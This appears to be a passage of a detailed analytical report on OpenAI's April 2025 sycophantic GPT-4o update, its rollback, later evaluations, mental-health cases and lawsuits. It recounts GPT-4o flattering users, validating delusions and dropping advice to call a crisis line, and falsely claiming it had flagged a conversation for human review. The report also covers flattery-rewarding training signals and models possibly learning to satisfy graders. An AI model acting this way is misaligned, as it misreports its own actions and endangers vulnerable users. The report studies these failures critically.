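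OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce "much of the negative impact", but has published no measurements of how well it worked. VentureBeat reported that AISafetyMemes posted its prompt about radio signals on Monday, after the change. If the account also generated the reply that day, the new instructions had failed in one of the cases where they mattered most, but the screenshot could just as well have been a day or two old.

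The prompt change was still a sensible first step. It was fast and easy to reverse, and OpenAI used it to limit the harm while it prepared the rollback.

### Two explanations, three days apart

OpenAI's 29 April explanation was only a few hundred words long. The company disclosed much more on 2 May, when it explained how it trains and tests models and how it had decided to launch this one.

| Subject | Post of 29 April | Post of 2 May |
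|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes, including a reward based on thumbs data, that together weakened the main reward signal |
| Checks before launch | Not discussed | No sycophancy test; a favourable user trial outweighed testers' doubts |
| Possible effects on users | Discomfort and distress | Risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour |
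| Communication with users | Not discussed | OpenAI had not announced the update proactively, and its release notes said too little |
| Main remedies | Changes to training and prompts, and a choice of personalities | Stricter review before launch, and more information about updates |

OpenAI's description of the danger became much more serious over five days. On Sunday, Altman called the model annoying. On Tuesday, the company wrote that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress. It did not say until Friday that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise safety concerns. VentureBeat had published the reply about medication and radio signals on Monday, so OpenAI could have given a more serious warning sooner. Users who read only the early statements would have had little reason to reconsider ChatGPT's advice.

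In its post of 29 April, OpenAI also treated the problem partly as a matter of taste. It wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised to let users choose among several personalities. That might help someone who finds the chatbot too cheerful, but it would do little for someone in a manic episode, who might well choose the personality that agreed with them. OpenAI left this out of its list of remedies on 2 May, which suggests that it had come to see the failure more clearly as one of safety and testing.

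On 29 April OpenAI had promised to change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would carry heavy weight. In its 2 May post, it named thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor to the problem but did not say whether it would keep training on them. Mowshowitz noticed the omission and argued that OpenAI should have promised to use such ratings only to assess models and never as a reward. A stricter check before launch can catch a flattering model, but OpenAI will keep producing such models if it keeps rewarding flattery.

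### The reforms promised on 2 May

OpenAI promised these changes to how it releases models:

- It would formally treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and faults of personality, as launch-blocking. It committed to stopping a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
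- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who had opted in could try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would give hands-on checks more weight in the final decision.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches matters most because it addresses the decision OpenAI got wrong in April. Under it, uneasy testers could stop a model that users in a trial had liked. But OpenAI did not say who would decide to block a launch or how much unease would be enough. Mowshowitz wanted testers to have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch would have to persuade them first, and thought the new policy was "at least a form of this".

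A sycophancy test, by contrast, guards mainly against a repeat of the same failure. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI tests for particular faults and not for worrying behaviour in general. He called for a test of everything in the Model Spec and a search for failures nobody had seen yet. OpenAI promised to test models against the Model Spec, which partly meets this demand. It also admitted that its evaluations would not catch everything and that it would continue to learn about some problems from real use.

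Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can read the release notes to see whether they mention known limitations, but only OpenAI knows how much weight it gives to testers' doubts, and the public may never learn about a launch that OpenAI blocks. Judging whether it kept its promises requires evidence from the months after the rollback.

### Speed and candour

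Lambert criticised OpenAI's training methods but thought the company had "handled the response very well". He expected people to cite the post of 2 May as one of the best descriptions of how a leading AI company decides to release a model. Willison had called the earlier post "relatively thin", though he found it notable that OpenAI had put anything about the problem on its news site. He was "delighted" with the 2 May post and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

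This praise seems deserved. OpenAI volunteered that it had no sycophancy test and had launched the model despite its testers' doubts. Outsiders could not have established either fact at the time, and both made the company look worse. OpenAI also withdrew a model that had scored well and that trial users had preferred, when it could have left the model in place and kept adjusting the instructions.

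Mowshowitz was harsher. He called the first explanation "paper thin" and thought the second showed a release process close to "a five alarm fire", because OpenAI had not tested for an obvious failure and had then overruled the experts who noticed something wrong. But he thanked the company for the second post and called its disclosures and changes "far better than nothing". His criticism is mainly of the launch, so one can accept it and still think OpenAI behaved well in disclosing so much.

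Critics also disagreed about motive. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports Mowshowitz's broader charge that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement". Lambert found that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed the flattery was deliberate and that OpenAI had withdrawn it only because of the backlash. He considered the flattery a simple error of training and evaluation. The quick withdrawal is only weak evidence for his view, because a company that cared only about engagement might also drop a model that was drawing public ridicule.

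Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, thought it was a mistake to focus on one company. He considered flattery the inevitable result of shaping chatbots' personalities with A/B tests, and he saw the same thing in Microsoft's Copilot. If he is right, OpenAI was no worse than its competitors but had less excuse for being surprised. The artist known as nearcyan responded to the first post by asking OpenAI to "take more responsibility" for its influence over millions of people. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, reported critics' view that the way the company pushed out updates might show "a potentially dangerous degree of carelessness".

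### Late detection and little notice

OpenAI says it was watching internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so it may not have learned of the problem from users alone. But complaints were already widespread, and the company has not described any internal measurement that revealed the problem. Users' mockery was an unreliable safeguard because it depended on the flattery being obvious. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If the flattery had been subtler, the model might have stayed in use for months.

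Plenty of users did not complain. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* noted with concern that many seemed to like the flattery, and Jang acknowledged that some people had enjoyed the model's outgoing personality. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reports the journalist Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke, which Coca-Cola launched in 1985 after it did well in taste tests, only for many customers to reject it. People may prefer a sweeter drink when they take a single sip but find a whole can unpleasant. The comparison helps to explain why the trial results differed so much from the public reaction, but it also suggests that a slightly less flattering version of the model might have stayed in use.

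OpenAI acted very quickly after Sunday, when it says the problem was clear. It changed the instructions that night and had begun the rollback a day later. But Altman had replied on Friday, two days before OpenAI made a change that required only new text. If the update seriously harmed 500 people a week, as in the earlier calculation with Hand's formula, about 140 of them would have been harmed in those two days, although new instructions would not have protected them all.

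Waiting over the weekend was defensible if OpenAI had seen only complaints about tone, because a hurried change to the instructions can have side effects and almost any update draws a few irritated posts. Waiting would be much harder to defend if staff had already seen replies that encouraged delusions. OpenAI has not said when it first saw such a reply.

OpenAI's communication with users was the weakest part of its response. The company said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Yet the update changed the personality of a product that people had come to use for "deeply personal advice", as OpenAI acknowledged a week later. Those people could not have known on Friday that their advice was coming from a more flattering model, and most had no reason to follow Altman on X. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion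 on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that there was "no accountability" and that a Twitter post was not enough.

The withdrawal had the same defect. OpenAI announced it in Altman's posts, a short entry in the release notes and articles on its website. Nothing public shows that it wrote to users individually or put a warning inside ChatGPT, where affected users would have seen it. Someone whom the model had congratulated on Saturday for stopping their medication would have found a more cautious chatbot on Wednesday but, unless they read the news, would not have learned that the earlier answer came from a model OpenAI had since withdrawn.

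## Flattery after the rollback, from May 2025 to the model's retirement

OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but it was one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model, the company also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use.

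The April update was in use for about five days. After the rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. If the number of users stayed the same and GPT-4o did one-twentieth as much harm per day as the update had, it would have done as much harm over those 100 days as the update did in five. Nobody outside OpenAI knows either daily rate, so this is only a reason not to treat the rollback as the end of the problem.

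### Evidence on the restored model

By 8 May, Adler was asking whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now". Outsiders could not easily check. Most researchers test models through the API, which other companies' software uses, so their tests miss the instructions and memories that ChatGPT adds to what the model reads. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of 56 conversations of 20 turns each, compares API testing with testing in ChatGPT because researchers almost never test the chat interfaces that people use.

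The most detailed public evidence comes from one conversation. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours and came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler got his permission to study the transcript of more than a million words. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that Adler ran it through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its study with MIT and then made public. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

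These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. Adler chose the transcript because the conversation had gone badly. If the same classifier found unwavering agreement in 60% of messages about recipes and holiday plans, 85% would be much less striking. OpenAI said only that Brooks had used "an earlier version of ChatGPT", so the figures can't be attributed to the March version in particular.

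The transcript is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring. The company had classifiers that could have picked out this conversation, but Adler told Fortune that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Landymore noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them. Some of the alarms would be false, but scale was not much of an obstacle, because OpenAI had already checked millions of conversations for the MIT study.

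When Brooks began to suspect that the chatbot was feeding his delusions, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as "a high-severity incident", which it had no ability to do. The claim was convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check. Brooks also wrote directly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. Their replies were largely generic, with advice on things like changing the name ChatGPT called him. Brooks's experience suggests that a private complaint could easily lead to no action unless thousands of people were making the same one on social media, as they had in April.

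Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because they are not limited to any one version of the model and journalists hear mostly about the worst outcomes. Some serious cases began before the April update. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe in April that he had contacted a conscious being inside OpenAI's software, and later that the company had killed it. Police shot him dead on 25 April, the day OpenAI finished rolling out the update, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. His beliefs had probably formed while he was using an earlier version.

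### GPT-5 and the first published scores

With GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy in post-training instead of relying on instructions. It collected conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This method resembles the penalty for flattery that researchers proposed in 2026. OpenAI did not say whether it still rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, but it continued to use people's preferences to train GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model answers a prompt.

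In offline tests of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the slower GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Checking these replies for sycophancy fixed a weakness of the April A/B test, which had measured whether users liked the model but not whether it flattered them.

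GPT-4o's successor scored almost three times as well, which suggests that the GPT-4o version still in use that summer had plenty of room for improvement. But OpenAI did not publish scores for the April update or the March version, so it is impossible to tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and it did not explain the scale or say whether the grader in the offline test was the one it had used in training. If it was, GPT-5 may have learned partly to satisfy that grader. The results from real traffic are relative, so they don't show how often replies were sycophantic. A 69% reduction would leave about 6% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 20%, but only 0.6% if it had been 2%.

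*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of GPT-5's launch, argues that penalising flattery a grader can recognise may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous in the long run. The reviewer still considered subtler sycophancy a large improvement in the short term. Vennemeyer and colleagues later measured excessive praise in more than half of GPT-5.4's responses to moral reasoning, which gives the worry some support. However, this may be the older kind of flattery that survived training rather than a new, better-hidden kind.

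Outside experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, compared the two models in October 2025, working with psychiatrists from Stanford University. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's symptoms instead of just recommending a crisis line. However, it failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Brooks's conversation was an extreme example of such a pattern, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated mental health crises, but it thought the model still responded poorly to people who felt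 addicted to chatbots.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after protests. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

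Users could miss GPT-4o as a friendly writing partner without wanting their delusions confirmed, and OpenAI could reasonably say that adults should be free to choose a model they have come to rely on. But OpenAI had just scored the restored model as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. The people most attached to GPT-4o probably included some of those its flattery had affected most, so their preference was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them.

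OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user on the company's forum copied out the announcement, which called the changes "subtle" and promised small touches such as "Good question", "not flattery". OpenAI also said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. The forum user was already complaining that "Great question!" had started to appear in replies. Landymore wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot sycophantic again. The company did not publish the scores that could settle the matter, but it had at least run a sycophancy test and told users about the change, neither of which it did in April.

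In mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

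The memo shows that OpenAI still faced the pressure to increase daily use that had favoured the April update. It does not prove that the company was willing to bring back flattery, because a company can also attract people by making its product more useful. A sycophancy test is most valuable under such pressure, provided that the people responsible for growth cannot overrule it.

### Users in distress

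On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users might be in a mental health crisis. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, as Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people. OpenAI also found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, though the two groups may overlap.

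These figures are most useful for estimating how many people a sycophantic model could endanger. They do not count people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had become the default, and many people with psychosis or mania would have been ill whether or not they used a chatbot.

The true number at risk could also be much larger. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are especially vulnerable to constant validation. They said studies suggest such people may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Most of them would show no sign of an emergency in a given week. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified the conversations and for not committing to regular updates. OpenAI had warned that its later measurements might not be comparable, which makes it hard for outsiders to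 tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the update cut replies that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations by 65–80%. By the autumn, ChatGPT also encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions, the small measure that OpenAI's safety researchers had let lapse before the April update. The company had also started searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

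### Retirement

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, probably several hundred thousand people. The share was higher among people who could use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most users do not pay.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and because newer models now offered what GPT-4o's admirers missed, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It presented the retirement as routine and did not mention sycophancy or safety, although it had known since at least August that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than its successor.

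GPT-4o remained available to some users after its retirement. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still listed it as available through the API, without specifying which versions. OpenAI promised there to give advance notice of any removal. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so a companion app built on GPT-4o could lack the instructions against flattery that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

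### Experiments on what flattery does to people

The best experimental evidence of harm appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng and colleagues tested whether sycophantic advice affects ordinary people, not only those who are already vulnerable. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then rated on a seven-point scale how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues designed one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models and another to disagree more.

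| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

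The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but still substantial for a single conversation. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. People who got sycophantic replies nevertheless rated them as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

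Neither a warm style nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If this holds for ChatGPT, a label reminding users that they are talking to an AI would do little to protect them. Letting them choose a less effusive personality would also do little, because a chatbot can endorse a bad decision in sober language.

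The experiments have important limits. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers recorded their intentions just after the exchange, not their later behavior. Cheng and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that they had asked for fairly low-stakes conflicts in the live chat to avoid distressing anyone.

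That earlier version appeared in October 2025, six months after the April update, so the results bear on causation, not on what OpenAI should have foreseen. They show that sycophantic advice can change people's judgment, not just please people who have already made up their minds. But they would help a plaintiff only a little, because none of the participants used the April update and courts do not award damages for being less willing to apologise.

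### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Some of the promises OpenAI made on 2 May 2025 can be checked against its conduct since the rollback. It has kept those about testing better than the others.

| Promise | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Scores for GPT-5, and an internal test of its warmer version | Kept in 2025; unverifiable for 2026 |
| Improve other offline evaluations and A/B tests | Simulated long conversations, and A/B tests that measure sycophancy | Kept |
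| Test whether models follow the Model Spec | Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts, published in 2026 | Kept |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Some announcements and detailed safety documents, but not always limitations | Partly kept |
| Treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests look good | Blocking tests for one powerful model; no public case of a launch blocked for flattery | Partly kept |
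| Give hands-on checks more weight | Internal decisions only | Unverifiable |
| Offer an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases" | Too vague a promise to check | Unverifiable |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, has no section on sycophancy. It has tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user talks with the model at length and tries to draw out bad answers. These tests are progress on the most dangerous consequences of flattery, because in April 2025 OpenAI's work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. But they might not catch a model that praises every business plan. OpenAI may still test for that privately, but outsiders can no longer follow the scores.

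Better tests also cover more ordinary conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran prompts chosen for their difficulty and also estimated how often the model would produce prohibited content on a sample resembling real traffic. The sample gives a better idea of how common a fault is, though the difficult prompts are more likely to reveal it.

OpenAI's communication has improved too. It released updates to GPT-4o under the same name, but by 2026 it was distinguishing the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant and publishing results for each. In the August document, it also disclosed where the new models did worse. But in its notice about a warmer GPT-5, it reassured users about sycophancy without mentioning any limitation. On this evidence, OpenAI tells people much more about its updates than it did in April 2025, but less consistently than it promised.

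The promise to block launches is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a new model must pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI introduced the tests after a security incident and because of Astra's hacking ability. They show that the company is now willing to delay a model's use because of its behaviour, which it was not willing to do in April 2025, but it might still not delay a model that was flattering but otherwise harmless.

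In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for paying users. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI described the difference as statistically significant but released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

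OpenAI had made a similar decision in April 2025, when it trusted a reassuring trial over one worrying result. But the August trial measured harmful replies, while the April trial had mostly measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI had also designed the simulated conversations to be unusually hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on them than any default model before June. The company knew what the warning was about, had a relevant reason to discount it and disclosed the conflict on the day of the launch. Even so, a trial can easily miss a rare failure that a difficult test is designed to expose, and OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing". It would have been more cautious to find out why the results disagreed before releasing the model.

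## How lawsuits and regulators have used the episode

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits quote OpenAI's explanation of the April update as an admission about GPT-4o. It is hard to blame the update for the best-known injuries, because they happened either before it shipped or after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The episode is more useful to these plaintiffs as evidence of what OpenAI knew by May 2025 and how quickly it could replace a model. Most of what follows about individual users comes from complaints, which give the plaintiffs' side and have not been tested in court.

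### From one family's suit to nine states

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, urged him to keep them from his family and gave him practical help. Seven more suits followed in November, four from the families of people who had died and three from people, including Allan Brooks, who said ChatGPT had harmed them.

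OpenAI and the seven November plaintiffs asked for these cases to go before one judge, but the Raines objected. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined twelve California cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. It also paused them all until a coordination judge took over, including any motions over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). The Raines had sued first, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting.

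*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

State governments have mostly sued over deception. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. States have also issued a joint subpoena that names sycophancy. OpenAI's response could show when employees opened the Slack channel on sycophancy and what Altman's lieutenants learned from the March emails.

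On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states had coordinated. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them more engaged and dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia had sued the month before and that dozens of private suits were under way.

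As private plaintiffs, the Raines have to prove that OpenAI's conduct contributed to Adam's death. A state suing over misleading claims generally doesn't have to tie them to one person's injury, so it can use the April update more freely. But it has to show that OpenAI misled people, not just that it was careless.

### The quotation the complaints share

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and had failed to "fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". It said that, as a result, GPT-4o had leaned toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

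The Raines and Kristie Carrier both quote this as an admission. Carrier's daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o encouraged Alice's despair and kept her talking instead of getting help. Florida also uses the quotation, applying it to the model that Adam Raine, Brooks and several others used.

All three leave out the words "in this update". Without them, OpenAI seems to be describing GPT-4o in general, when it was describing a version that people used for about five days. The broader claim may well be true, since Altman complained about "the last couple" of updates and OpenAI later scored GPT-4o as nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. But the quoted sentence doesn't prove it, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably point out the omission.

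Carrier's lawyers also write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", but they then quote the company's statement that it had failed to account for something, which is closer to negligence than to a plan. Florida likewise suggests intent by calling sycophancy a "feature" designed to draw users into deeper conversations. OpenAI did want people to come back every day, and that may have made it too willing to accept a flattering model, but there is no public evidence that anyone set out to make the April update sycophantic.

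Carrier and the Raines have a practical reason to allege intent, because they are asking for punitive damages, which in California require more than carelessness. They therefore allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded its users' safety, which is close to recklessness. The decision to launch the April update despite testers' doubts would seem to support that claim better than a sentence about short-term feedback. Yet in their factual allegations, neither Carrier nor Florida mentions those doubts or OpenAI's statement that it had no sycophancy test. Both concentrate on GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, when, they allege, Altman overruled safety staff and cut months of testing to a week.

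This choice makes sense given whom they represent. Anyone who used GPT-4o could have a claim if OpenAI designed it badly from the beginning, but if the fault lay in one update, the claim belongs mainly to people who used that update.

Brooks's *Amended Complaint* uses the episode more carefully. Brooks notes that OpenAI admitted to a sycophancy problem in April and alleges that the "purported rollback did not stop what happened" to him. He only has to show that OpenAI knew about the problem and fixed too little of it, not that the April update harmed him.

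### What the dates rule out

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on 24 April 2025 and had largely replaced it by the end of 29 April.

| Event | Date in 2025 | Relation to the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's death | 11 April | 13 days before the rollout |
| Shooting at Florida State University | 17 April | 7 days before |
| Alice Carrier asks ChatGPT about suicide methods | 17 April | 7 days before |
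| Flattering message to Alice that her mother cites | 21 April | 3 days before |
| Earliest dated message in Brooks's complaint | 13 May | 2 weeks after the rollback |
| Alice Carrier's death | 2 July | 9 weeks after the rollback |

The update can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death or to the Florida State University shooting, which killed two people and which Florida blames partly on ChatGPT. Brooks's crisis began in May, after OpenAI had restored the March version.

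Brooks and Alice Carrier both used ChatGPT before and after the update, so either may have used the updated version during those five days. Brooks alleges no harm before May. Alice's mother alleges that by the end of April the chatbot had become more "servient" and had deepened Alice's attachment to it. But the dated example is from 21 April, when an earlier version was in use. Alice had written that her girlfriend's mother was angry with her, and GPT-4o answered, "if she's mad that's on her". The reply is sycophantic because Alice's side of the story wasn't enough to support that judgment.

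The most serious sycophancy alleged in the complaint came in early July. GPT-4o suggested that Alice call a crisis line. When she replied angrily that such lines were useless, it agreed, writing that for people like her calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and that it wouldn't push the idea. The model dropped sound advice because the user disliked it. This exchange happened two months after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

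A plaintiff could still argue that the update had lasting effects. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if it was not the only or most recent cause. Someone who came to trust ChatGPT much more during those five days might have acted on that trust weeks later. To make this argument for Alice, her mother would need messages from 24 to 29 April that show a change. Any such messages should be easy to find, because each one has a date and OpenAI should be able to tell which version of the model wrote it.

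The strongest claims over the update itself would come from people who acted on ChatGPT's advice that week, for example by stopping a medication. None of the best-known plaintiffs has alleged this, but people may still have been hurt. Someone who had a bad week and then recovered might never have connected it with a change in ChatGPT, particularly since OpenAI didn't notify users individually.

### Knowledge and a feasible fix

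The episode is strong evidence of what OpenAI knew by the time of any injuries after the rollback. By 2 May the company had written that a sycophantic model could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Its best excuse for the April launch was that it thought flattery was annoying but harmless. It couldn't offer that excuse for anything GPT-4o wrote to Brooks later in May or to Alice Carrier in July.

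The posts help the Raines much less, because an explanation published on 29 April can't show what OpenAI knew before 11 April. The family relies on other evidence, alleging that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that this triggered no intervention. If that is right, OpenAI's software had detected the danger to Adam, which is more specific than any general warning about sycophancy.

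Plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI could have done something better. The rollback helps them because it shows that the company could replace ChatGPT's model in about a day. But OpenAI replaced the April update with the March version, and Brooks's delusion developed after the rollback. Brooks therefore needs to point to a different fix, such as an older version of GPT-4o or a limit on very long conversations.

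Carrier's complaint offers some support for restoring a version older than March's. She alleges that ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately throughout 2024, when it encouraged her to call a helpline and talk to people she trusted, and that later updates changed this. OpenAI could have restored a version from that period but preferred to keep the March version's gains in mathematics and coding, which a jury might consider a poor trade. But by the summer Alice's circumstances had also changed and ChatGPT had stored more information about her, so an older model might also have responded inappropriately.

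Brooks had a more direct comparison, between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. He alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and that it reassured him each time. He then described his discoveries to Gemini, which told him the chance they were real was "approaching 0%". This suggests that a chatbot could have given him the right answer, although Gemini was reading a fresh summary while ChatGPT was continuing a conversation of several hundred hours. A new ChatGPT conversation might also have given him the right answer. If so, the remedy would have been to test and limit long conversations, whichever version of GPT-4o OpenAI used.

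The Raines make a similar point about testing. In its August 2025 safety document for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The family infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts, although it had built the model for long conversations. If the family is right, this was the same kind of failure as the April launch, in which good scores came from tests that couldn't reveal the fault.

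The Raines argue that a fix was feasible by pointing to OpenAI's earlier guidelines rather than the rollback. They allege that from 2022 until May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in its guidelines to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm, and that the company then replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. OpenAI still made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted books. If a company once took a precaution and still takes it for other requests, that is very good evidence that the precaution was feasible. It is less clear whether a flat refusal is the safest answer to someone in despair, since it could leave them feeling rejected.

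### Whether a jury could hear about the rollback

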